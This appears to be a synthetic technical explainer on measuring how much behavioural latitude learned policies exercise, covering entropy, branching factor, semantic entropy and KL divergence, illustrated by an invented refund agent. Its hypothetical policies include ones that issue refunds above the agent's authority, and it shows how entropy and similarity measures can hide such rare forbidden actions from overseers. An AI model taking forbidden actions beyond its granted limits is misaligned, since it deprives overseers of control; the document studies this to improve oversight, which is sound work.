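# Measuring how much behavioural latitude a learned policy exercises

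## What behavioural latitude means and what varies

Behavioural latitude is the room a policy has to act in different ways. In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. A learned policy is produced by training, such as a language model, a software agent that runs on one, or a robot's controller. Training determines only part of what a policy does. A model that has learned to answer customers politely can still answer briefly or at length, grant or refuse a request, and act differently from one day to the next.

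Behavioural latitude has no settled technical definition, and researchers measure several different quantities. These include the entropy of a policy's choices (how unpredictable a single draw is); its KL divergence from another policy (how much its probabilities differ from that policy's); the variation in its behaviour across repeated runs, reworded prompts and separate trainings; the share of possible actions it ever takes; and the discretion it exercises in cases that written rules don't cover. The same policy can score high on one measure and low on another. Anyone who oversees such a system needs to know which measures track consequential behaviour and which mostly reflect different wordings of the same thing.

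### Policies, actions and trajectories

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard model. An agent meets an environment that is in some state *s*. The agent draws an action *a* from its policy, written π(*a*|*s*). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. Leaving the rewards aside, a trajectory τ of *T* steps has the probability

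$$\Pr(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\;\times\;\pi(a_0|s_0)\,q(s_1|s_0,a_0)\;\times\;\cdots\;\times\;\pi(a_{T-1}|s_{T-1})\,q(s_T|s_{T-1},a_{T-1})$$

where μ gives the chances of each starting state and *q* the chances of each next state. Only the π factors belong to the policy. Suppose an agent looks up an order with probability 0.9, the database shows damage in 60% of cases, and the agent then pays a refund with probability 0.5. That trajectory has probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. If better packaging halves the damage rate, the figure falls to 0.135 with no change in the policy at all.

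Rewards rarely determine behaviour fully. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) point out in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* that policies with distinct behaviour can earn the same return. For example, if an agent earns one point in training for every case it closes, closing a case with a refund earns the same reward as closing it with a refusal.

A language model's "action" can mean either a single token, which is a word or piece of a word, or something the system does with a string of tokens, such as querying a database or making a payment. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the loop that connects the two. The model receives a context drawn from the goal, the conversation, stored material, the available tools and the state of the outside world, and it writes a string of tokens one at a time. A program parses the string into an action,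 the environment responds, and the loop starts again. One can therefore treat the same system as a policy over tokens or as a policy over parsed actions.

### A refund request and five policies

In an invented example, a customer-service agent handles a complaint about a damaged order worth $80. Its employer lets it refund up to $50 on its own. The agent can refund within that limit, decline, escalate the case to a person, or break the rules by refunding more. An observer measures change against the reference policy, which for a language model is often the version before reinforcement learning. The other four policies are possible results of further training.

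| Policy | Refund within limit | Decline | Escalate | Refund above limit (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policies B and D are equally predictable, but one of them always breaks the rule, while policy A never breaks it despite being hard to predict. Policy C looks almost the same as D, but it overpays as often as the reference policy and no longer escalates.

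### Granted, available and exercised latitude

The employer's rules grant the agent three of the four actions. If the payment software rejects any refund over $50, the agent cannot take the forbidden action, but if the software accepts the payment, all four actions are available. Exercised latitude is what the agent does with the actions available to it, and the table describes it for a setting in which all four are available. Policy D exercises very little latitude, although the rules grant it as much as they grant policy A.

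Public administration researchers drew a similar distinction long before anyone applied it to software. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, reviewed research on welfare offices, schools and police forces and found that "discretion" was used for both the freedom a rule maker grants and the way officials use that freedom, which he calls "discretion-as-used". The freedom granted helps explain what officials do, which is the conduct that "discretion-as-used" describes. Hupe also borrows a distinction from Evans, who writes on social work, between official authority to act and the mere power to act where effective control is absent. The refund agent with permissive payment software has the second kind of power over the last column of the table.

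Developers of AI systems grant latitude in writing. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the rules OpenAI sets for its models, expects a model acting as an agent to fill in missing details while controlling side effects in the world. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents need such discretion because instructions are inevitably incomplete. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a more formal account, in which all the behaviours open to an agent are narrowed to a permitted set and the agent selects the one with the highest expected value. (It calls the constraint a "policy", a term reinforcement learning uses for the rule by which an agent chooses actions.) An agent may select a single behaviour even from a large permitted set, so the amount of latitude granted is a poor guide to how varied its behaviour will be.

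Capability is different from latitude, though the two are easy to confuse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which designers mean an agent to act without its user, and notes that a highly capable agent may still have little of it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Part of the evidence comes from its own staff, whose coding agent doubled its success rate on their hardest tasks from August to December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures don't show whether the agent's behaviour became more varied.

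Entropy, divergence, spread and coverage are all calculated from a policy's behaviour, so they measure the latitude it exercises. Granted latitude is the standard for judging whether that behaviour stayed within bounds.

### Where variation comes from

A claim that a policy "varies" is incomplete unless it specifies what the experimenter let vary. The five sources to specify are sampling, prompt wording, the environment, the training seed and the model version.

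Sampling enters when the system picks a token. The model computes a score *z* for each candidate, and a decoder turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature, *T*, flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. Suppose we treat the refund agent's choice among its four actions as a single draw (a real agent writes an action in many tokens, so the effect is less direct). Raising each reference probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling then gives 0.395, 0.306, 0.243 and 0.056 at a temperature of 2. The forbidden refund rises from one case in a hundred to more than one in twenty, with no change to the model's weights. At a temperature of 0.5, it drops to about one case in 3,800. At zero, the decoder always takes the most likely action, and the reference policy becomes indistinguishable from D.

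Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical runs. Hydari and Iqbal explain that servers process requests in batches, and that changing the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then differ too. Even with sampling, two copies of a model will produce the same text if they have the same weights, context, decoder, numerical conditions and stream of pseudo-random numbers.

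Wording can change a policy's behaviour even when sampling adds no variation. For example, the refund agent might run at zero temperature and refund $50 in ten runs out of ten. A curter version of the same complaint might make "decline" the most likely action, and the agent would then decline in all ten runs. Only comparing the two wordings reveals this difference, because repeated runs of either one give the same result.

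Published results differ on how much a prompt's wording affects behaviour, partly because they count different things. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested agents without an assigned task, using prompts with the same meaning but different phrasing. In an education scenario, the small model Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. Yet each model stayed in the same broad class of outcome under every rewording. The models were small and old, and each condition had only ten runs, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than the percentages. *Propensity Inference* (2026) counted unsanctioned behaviour instead and found that rephrasing user instructions had practically no influence. Properties that bore on the task, such as instructions about when to escalate, had large effects. Changing these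 properties alters what the prompt asks for, so it should be classed separately from paraphrase.

The environment varies independently of the policy. For example, a database row changes, a web page goes down, or a customer replies differently. Fixing the random numbers doesn't prevent these changes, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the policy has to record the tool responses and replay them.

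The training seed is the random number that fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. The same recipe can produce different policies with different seeds, so A and D might come from one company's training script. A sampling seed fixes only the random draws of a finished model, but papers often call both "seed". *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) means sampling seeds when it asks each model the same question under ten seeds, so its results give no information about retraining. When a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the paper treats the spread as undefined, because a spread of zero would make a model that refuses look perfectly stable.

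Model version is the source of variation that outsiders control least, because a provider can replace the weights or the serving software without changing the model's name. A difference in behaviour between January and June may therefore reflect two policies rather than variation within one.

More runs solve only some of these problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random components (test items, prompt variants, repeated runs), which shrink with averaging over more of them, from design choices such as temperature, model and scoring method. A thousand runs at one temperature do not measure behaviour at another. When a design leaves out a source of variance, its effect is also counted under the other sources. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides variance in correct answers among item difficulty, prompt form and run,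 and treats its reported prompt share as an upper bound on what prompt changes alone contribute.

### The level at which behaviour counts as different

Two runs can differ in their tokens, meaning, actions or outcomes. Four invented runs of the refund agent show how much the measured latitude can depend on which of these we compare.

| Run | Message to the customer | Action | Money the customer receives |
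|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I have refunded $50 to your card." | Refund $50 | $50 |
| 2 | "$50 is on its way back to your card." | Refund $50 | $50 |
| 3 | "A colleague will decide by tomorrow." | Escalate | $50, after a colleague agrees |
| 4 | "Please send a photo for my colleague to review." | Escalate | $50, after a colleague agrees |

The runs contain four texts, three meanings, two actions and one payment, so an observer could accurately report high variation or none, depending on which they count. Even the last column depends on a judgement. Escalation takes staff time and makes the customer wait, so an employer who cares about delay would count two outcomes. The four actions in the running example also depend on a judgement, since "refund within limit" counts $5 and $50 refunds as the same action.

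Small differences in text can also have large effects. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent that filters a database for "active" customers in one run and for "active" or "pending" customers in another. The two queries would score as similar on a measure of textual similarity, though they select different customers.

Comparing actions is closer to what an overseer wants, but it can also mislead. Kanervisto and colleagues built simple simulated worlds and compared pairs of policies by their actions, the states they visited and their returns. In a "doorway" world, a single action decided whether an agent ever reached the far side. The two policies chose nearly the same actions overall, but one never got through. In a world where chance increasingly overrode the agent's choices, comparing actions still showed a large difference between the policies after both had come to move at random. In another,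 the policies differed only in places that neither could reach. Comparing visited states gave the right answer each time, but it required running every policy in the environment, with more runs where the environment was noisy.

Suppose we change the refund agent's reference policy by moving the 0.01 probability of the forbidden refund to "decline". The probabilities become 0.50, 0.31, 0.19 and 0. The two policies agree in 99 cases out of 100, but only the reference policy ever pays a refund it has no authority to give.

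The choice of level can change whether the prompt or repeated sampling appears to explain more of the variation. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 language models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 responses to each prompt from each model. They then split the variance among the model, the prompt, the interaction between them, and repeated sampling. For the originality of the ideas, prompts explained 36% of the variance and repeated sampling 11%. For the number of ideas in the same responses, prompts explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. Some of the prompts changed the strategy (one assigned the model a creative persona), so the 36% does not estimate the effect of paraphrasing alone.

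## Policy entropy, from words to actions

Entropy is a standard measure of how unpredictable a policy's choices are. Its value depends on what the observer counts as a choice, so the same agent can have high entropy over its words and none over its actions.

### Entropy at a single decision

For a policy π in state *s*, entropy is

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log \pi(a|s)$$

The surprise of action *a* is −log π(*a*|*s*), which is zero for an action the policy is sure to take and large for a rare one. Entropy averages the surprise over all actions, weighting each by its probability, so actions that the policy never takes add nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The entropy of a policy with four actions is at most ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, when all four are equally likely.

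Policy A of the refund agent chooses each of three actions with probability 1/3. Each action has a surprise of ln 3, so the policy's entropy is 1.10 nats. Policy C's entropy is 0.98 × 0.020 + 0.01 × 4.605 + 0.01 × 4.605, or 0.11 nats.

| Policy | Entropy (nats) | Cases with a forbidden refund |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.07 | 1% |
| A | 1.10 | 0% |
| B | 0 | 100% |
| C | 0.11 | 1% |
| D | 0 | 0% |

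Policies B and D have the same entropy because the formula uses only the probabilities and ignores what the actions are. Swapping the labels on the two kinds of refund turns D into B and leaves the entropy at zero. Policy C has about a tenth of the reference policy's entropy, yet it overpays just as often.

The direction of a change in entropy also doesn't show whether a policy has stopped issuing forbidden refunds. Either of two changes to the reference policy would end them. Moving their 1% of probability to "decline" lowers the entropy from 1.07 to 1.03 nats, while replacing the whole policy with policy A raises it to 1.10.

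### Averages over states and sums along a run

A policy faces many states, so researchers usually report an average:

$$\bar H(\pi) = \sum_s d(s)\, H(\pi(\cdot|s))$$

Here *d*(*s*) is how often state *s* occurs. For a language model that chooses tokens, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the entropy over the tokens of each response, and then over responses and prompts. This gives every response equal weight, so one token in a 10-token reply counts as much as ten tokens in a 100-token reply.

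Average entropy can hide the states that matter most. Suppose an agent acts with certainty in 99 of 100 equally common states, and in the remaining state it is equally likely to delete a customer's account or keep it. Its average entropy is only 0.007 nats.

For a whole sequence of tokens *Y*₁ to *Y*ₙ, written in answer to prompt *x*, the chain rule adds up the entropy of each step given the steps before it:

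$$H(Y_{1:N}\,|\,x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} H(Y_t \,|\, x, Y_{1:t-1})$$

The same rule applies to a trajectory, except that the environment now contributes entropy too. In the earlier example, the refund agent looks up an order with probability 0.9, finds damage in 60% of cases and then pays with probability 0.5. If the run ends when the agent skips the look-up, and the agent always declines when there is no damage, the four possible trajectories have probabilities of 0.10, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.27, and an entropy of 1.31 nats. The decision to look up the order contributes 0.33 nats, the database 0.61 and the decision to pay 0.37, so nearly half of the unpredictability comes from the database. If better packaging halves the damage rate, the policy's contribution falls from 0.70 to 0.51 nats even though the policy is unchanged, because the agent reaches the decision to pay less often.

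Variety within one prompt also differs from variety across prompts. If half of all customers report damage, one agent might refund all of them and decline everyone else, while another ignores the complaint and refunds or declines with equal probability. Each agent's pooled actions have an entropy of 0.69 nats, but for any single prompt the first agent's entropy is zero and the second's is 0.69. The pooled entropy equals the average entropy within prompts plus the information that the prompt gives about the action. An overseer would usually want this information term to be high, because it means the agent responds to the details of each case.

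Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, lowers output diversity both within and across inputs (cited in Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*).

### The branching factor and its estimation

A long text has more total entropy than a short one simply because it contains more tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, remove this effect with the branching factor:

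$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N}\,|\,x)}{N}\right)$$

The term "branching factor" treats generation as a tree that forks at every token. A text with entropy *H* is as unpredictable as a choice among exp(*H*) equally likely texts. A regular tree with *B* branches at each of *N* forks has *B*ᴺ endpoints, and setting *B*ᴺ equal to exp(*H*) gives *B* = exp(*H*/*N*). A model that assigns probability 1 to a single token at every step has a branching factor of 1, and one that always chooses between two equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 2.

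*H* can't be computed exactly for long texts, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Yang and colleagues estimate it from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they add up the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position. By the chain rule, the expected value of this sum is *H*. For longer outputs, they save memory by using only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, −(1/*N*) log *P*(*y*).

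This shortcut works because, at each step, the surprise of the chosen token equals the entropy on average, whatever came before. The differences between the two at separate steps are therefore uncorrelated. Since each difference has a bounded variance, the variance of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. Yang and colleagues recommend the full calculation for outputs below a threshold of 20 to 50 tokens.

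The estimates tend to be too low because small samples often miss rare continuations with high entropy. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimate kept rising as the number of samples grew from 4 to 64. Yang and colleagues advise reading the values as lower bounds and relying more on ratios between models. Comparing raw values across model families is also unsound, because families divide text into tokens differently and longer tokens tend to give a smaller branching factor.

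Measured entropy also depends on the sampling settings. The main experiments used nucleus sampling at 0.9, in which the decoder keeps the most likely tokens until they make up 90% of the probability and discards the rest. If we treat the refund agent's action as a single token, this setting reduces policy C to its most likely action, so its measured entropy is zero, the same as D's. The setting also removes the forbidden refund from the reference policy. Removing it is accurate if the deployed agent samples in the same way, but if the agent samples from the full distribution, the measurement omits the action an overseer is looking for.

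Averaging over tokens can also hide an important choice. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens, of which 199 are certain and one is an even choice between approving a request and deleting an account. Its branching factor is exp(0.693/200), or 1.003. Yang and colleagues give a related example with two-token texts. One model chooses evenly between two tokens at each step, while another chooses evenly among four at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2, although the second model makes its only choice at the first token.

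Counting the words in a sample cannot replace measuring the policy's probabilities. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor was positively related to the share of distinct word sequences in the outputs for some models and tasks, negatively related for others, and sometimes unrelated. Entropy calculated from word frequencies also depends on the amount of text. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) found that larger samples looked more diverse, and greatly reduced this effect by drawing the same number of tokens (703) for every comparison.

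### What alignment tuning does to entropy

A base model has learned only to predict text, and alignment tuning trains it further to follow instructions and respect people's preferences. Yang and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of the Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on exam questions, news, stories, writing without banned words, and continuing random strings. The aligned models' branching factor was generally two to five times lower, and at the first positions of an output it was sometimes ten times lower, about 1.2 instead of 12. Tuning made more difference than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

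The branching factor also tended to fall as an output grew longer, in both base and aligned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again. Models therefore seem to narrow their choices as they condition on their own text, while alignment tuning sets how narrow those choices are at the start and how fast they narrow.

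Unexpected events also widened agents' choice of tokens. In one test, an agent controlling a warehouse robot learned either that all was going to plan or that a cart blocked its corridor. News of the blockage raised the branching factor of the agent's next output, though the effect was smaller in heavily aligned models and sometimes close to zero. Measurements from smooth runs may therefore understate how unpredictable an agent is when its plan fails. The test did not measure actions separately, and a wider choice of tokens in the revised plan need not mean a wider choice of actions.

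Yang and colleagues then asked whether alignment tuning creates this narrow behaviour or draws out something the base model can already do. They let the base model Llama-3-70B write the answers, but whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the small aligned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped, quickly on general instructions and more slowly on exam questions. A few words in an aligned style are therefore enough to make a base model's answers predictable. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that tuning works the same way, but the experiment doesn't show this. Together with the random-token test, the result suggests that low entropy under ordinary prompts is weak evidence that a model has lost its other behaviours.

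The main results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Yang and colleagues also found a drop in branching factor in OLMo-2 and Qwen3-4B, although it was milder in OLMo-2. The training stage that caused the larger drop differed between two sizes of OLMo-2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on example answers reduced the branching factor by 42.3%, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6% respectively.

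Karouzos and colleagues tested a newer family, Olmo 3, on 15 tasks at 13 points in its training. They measured the diversity of sampled answers rather than entropy, mainly using the average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings. This distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the version trained to reason step by step and 0.11 in the version trained to answer directly. Models trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model kept 93% of their diversity on average. The large losses came mostly from fine-tuning on example answers, and their size varied with the examples used.

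In the same study, the reasoning model's score for varied vocabulary on a story-writing task rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A measure based on words would have shown an increase in latitude. The measure of meaning could also mislead. On questions about contested values, it fell by 78%, yet the reasoning model's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or incoherence. In either case, an overseer who looked only at how similar the answers were could have missed that the model's position changed from one run to the next.

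Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming task and 83% on a test of following instructions. A drop in diversity can therefore mean fewer errors, fewer good alternatives or both.

Low token entropy does not guarantee stable outcomes either. Yang and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied when models answered science questions once each. Among models of similar size, those with a lower branching factor tended to vary less. But two reasoning models of different sizes had the same branching factor, 1.23, and the standard deviation of accuracy was 14.3 points for the one with 70 billion parameters and 27.1 points for the one with 8 billion.

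### Entropy and reward in reasoning training

Entropy has a different role in training models to reason. Developers often use reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, and the model's entropy tends to fall as its score rises. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, quote a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to this pattern:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here *R* is performance, *H* is the average token entropy, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. With a positive *a*, performance rises as entropy falls and reaches a ceiling of *b* − *a* when no entropy remains. *PEAR* (2025) summarises the mechanism that Cui and colleagues proposed: entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already likely and also earn more reward than average. This concerns developers because a model can learn only from what it tries, and a model that always writes the same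 solution has nothing new to learn from. (Entropy during training may also affect how far separate training runs diverge.)

The formula describes a correlation under one kind of training. Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded low entropy directly, regardless of whether the answers were right. The mathematics scores of their base models generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below the starting level. One model already specialised in mathematics kept improving. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

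An overseer can't determine from any of this whether a policy is safe, because *R* counts only what the task rewards. A refund agent rewarded for every closed case would score as well with policy B as with policy D.

However, high entropy during reasoning can reflect more than wording. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found it at words such as "first", "because" and "however", which connect one step of an argument to the next. A different word there may lead to a different line of reasoning, but not necessarily to a different action, because two lines of reasoning can end in the same decision.

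### Continuous actions

A robot chooses forces, angles and speeds from a continuous range. For a probability density *p*, the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral, which gives the differential entropy:

$$h = -\int p(a)\,\log p(a)\,da$$

If a robot places a part at random, with equal probability density across a width *w*, the density is 1/*w* and the differential entropy is ln *w*. For a width of half a metre, the entropy is ln 0.5, or −0.69 nats. Measured in centimetres, the same behaviour has an entropy of ln 50, or 3.91 nats. The value can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. In *D* dimensions, multiplying every coordinate by *c* adds *D* ln *c* to the entropy. A single value therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparisons are valid only between policies that use the same action coordinates and units. Zero also no longer indicates a deterministic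 policy, since a policy that always takes exactly the same continuous action has a differential entropy of minus infinity.

Researchers can estimate differential entropy from samples without knowing the density. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, use the Kozachenko–Leonenko method, which relies on the distance between each sample and its neighbours. They draw *K* actions in one state and measure the distance ρ from each action to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. A ball of that radius holds roughly *k*/*K* of the probability, and its volume is *c*ρᴰ, where *c* is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The density near the action is therefore about *k*/(*Kc*ρᴰ). Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the samples gives

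$$\hat h = \psi(K) - \psi(k) + \log c + \frac{D}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log \rho_i$$

where ψ, the digamma function, is close to a logarithm and corrects for the small number of neighbours. If the actions crowd together so that every distance halves, the estimate falls by *D* ln 2. Simsir and Oguz repeat the calculation in many states and average the results. They also add a tiny constant to each distance to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so the estimate for a nearly deterministic policy partly reflects that constant.

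Simsir and Oguz applied the estimator to a simulated robot hand while reinforcement learning adapted its policy. Their method adjusts the random input to the policy and limits the size of the adjustment. It reduced action entropy less than an earlier method that lacked the limit. But entropy at each state does not measure how many routes a robot takes. A robot that always passes an obstacle on the left, at a point spread evenly over a 10 cm band, has an entropy of ln 0.10, or −2.30 nats, when position is measured in metres. A robot that passes on the left or the right with equal probability, each time within a 1 cm band, has two routes but a lower entropy of ln 0.02, or −3.91 nats. Simsir and Oguz checked the number of routes separately, in a task with four equally rewarding goals, by counting how many of 1,000 test runs reached each goal. The earlier method collapsed to a single goal, while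 theirs kept reaching several when it allowed only small adjustments.

### Separating wording from meaning

Much of a language model's entropy comes from having many ways to express the same thing. If every text has exactly one meaning, the entropy of the words splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{words}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{words}\,|\,\text{meaning})$$

This follows from the chain rule. The words determine the meaning, so the joint entropy of words and meaning equals the entropy of the words. That joint entropy is also the entropy of the meaning plus the entropy of the words given the meaning.

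Suppose one agent always approves a request and picks one of eight equally likely phrasings. Its words have an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and its action has zero entropy. A second agent is equally likely to approve the request or delete the customer's account, and uses one fixed sentence for each. Its words have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all from the choice of action. The harmless agent therefore has three times the word entropy of the dangerous one, even though its action never varies.

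The same split works at every level of description, as the four example runs of the refund agent show when each is equally likely.

| What the observer counts | Groups of runs | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.39 |
| Meanings | 1 and 2 together, 3, 4 | 1.04 |
| Actions | 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 0.69 |
| Payments received | all together | 0 |

Merging groups never raises entropy, and any drop measures the variation that the coarser description ignores. Counting only payments lowers the entropy from 1.39 nats to zero.

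Token-level measures can't make this distinction, as Yang and colleagues illustrate with two invented policies. The first splits its probability evenly between two near-synonyms that lead to almost identical text, and has a branching factor of 2. The second writes one token with probability 0.99 and another, which leads to completely different text, with probability 0.01. Its branching factor is about 1.06. The second policy resembles policy C, whose rare deviation is a forbidden payment.

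One solution is to label the outputs and calculate the entropy of the labels. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) did this for stories. A language model labelled each story on eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels. Instruction-tuned models had much lower entropy than their base versions, and larger tuned models mostly had lower entropy than smaller ones. This method measures variety only in those eight attributes, so two stories with the same labels could still have opposite morals.

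### Semantic entropy and the choice of classes

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, without predefined labels. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They expected a model that was uncertain about a fact to give answers with different meanings when asked repeatedly.

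The calculation starts with several sampled answers to one question. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a version in which each answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, divided by the total for the sampled answers. A second model checks whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Answers that entail each other go into the same cluster. Adding up the probabilities in each cluster gives a distribution over meanings, and semantic entropy is the entropy of that distribution. For the refund agent, the two messages that confirm a $50 refund would share a cluster, but the two escalation messages would not, because a promise of a decision by tomorrow doesn't entail a request for a photo.

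*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the original method as foundational and points out its strong assumption that sameness of meaning is transitive. If one answer means the same as a second, and the second the same as a third, then the first and third must also match. Real judgements may not follow this rule. A classifier might match "refund today" with "refund soon", and "refund soon" with "refund next week", but not "refund today" with "refund next week". *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) compares each new answer with a single representative of each cluster, so the entropy can depend on the order of the answers. If "soon" arrives first, all three answers join its cluster and the entropy is zero. If the order is "today", "soon", "next week", the last answer starts a new cluster and, with equal probabilities, the entropy is 0.64 nats.

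In some of the same paper's experiments, the classifier read at most 100 tokens of the two answers combined. With long answers, it could therefore miss a difference in the final sentence, where an agent often states what it has done.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) explains that splitting paraphrases into separate clusters makes entropy too high, while merging different meanings makes it too low. Splitting eight versions of an approval prompts a needless review, but merging an approval with a deletion hides a serious choice from the overseer. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared clustering methods with a person's groupings of the same answers. A method that grouped answers by the distance between their numerical representations scored between 0.60 and 0.88 on several measures of agreement, where 1 would be perfect.

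Some later methods replace the yes-or-no judgement with degrees of similarity. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which assigns a weight to every pair of answers and calculates entropy from the resulting network. It can represent two answers as related without treating them as equivalent, and it reduces to the original semantic entropy when the answers fall into separate blocks. Someone still has to choose what the weights measure. If they measure how similar the sentences are, they may not reflect that "I refunded $50" describes a permitted payment and "I refunded $80" does not.

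Small samples cause a further error because they tend to miss rare meanings. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* reports that McCabe and colleagues found the usual approximations of semantic entropy too low, and corrected them by estimating how many meanings the model could produce. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) proves that when judgments of whether two answers mean the same thing are unreliable, rare meanings determine how hard semantic entropy is to estimate, and far fewer answers are needed if few meanings can be rare. Fifty runs of policy C would include no forbidden refund about 60% of the time, so even a perfect judge would often have no example to classify.

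The original method collects answers by repeating a fixed prompt, whereas another method, SAC3, samples across reworded prompts and across models. A high SAC3 score may therefore reflect disagreement between models rather than latitude in any one of them.

The judge that decides whether two outputs are the same usually reads text, but an agent's overseer cares about effects. Suppose the refund agent always writes "I have refunded your order", but instructs the payment software to send $50 half the time and $80 the other half. Its messages have a semantic entropy of zero, while grouping the payment instructions into permitted and forbidden amounts gives 0.69 nats. The classes therefore have to come from a record of what the agent did and from the employer's decision about which differences matter. A judge of meaning would separate refunds of $49 and $50, which the employer may regard as the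 same. An agent that chose evenly between those refunds would then have the same entropy as one that chose evenly between approving a request and deleting an account.

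## Divergence from a reference policy

Entropy describes a policy by itself. An overseer who already knows one policy, such as a model before reinforcement learning, may instead want to know how far a new policy has moved from it. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π₀. For a single state *s*, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}$$

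The fraction is how many times more likely an action is under the policy than under the reference. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this fraction over the actions the policy takes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

### Three measures of change

Policy D of the refund agent always refunds within the limit, which the reference policy does half the time, so D's divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Policy C's divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.50) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.01), or 0.63 nats. The last term, for the forbidden refund, is zero because C overpays exactly as often as the reference policy does.

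Researchers also use total variation and chi-squared divergence. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of actions. Chi-squared divergence, written χ², averages the ratio instead of its logarithm and subtracts 1, so very large ratios count for far more.

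| Policy | Total variation | KL (nats) | χ² | Cases with a forbidden refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0% |
| C | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1% |
| D | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0% |
| B | 0.99 | 4.61 | 99 | 100% |

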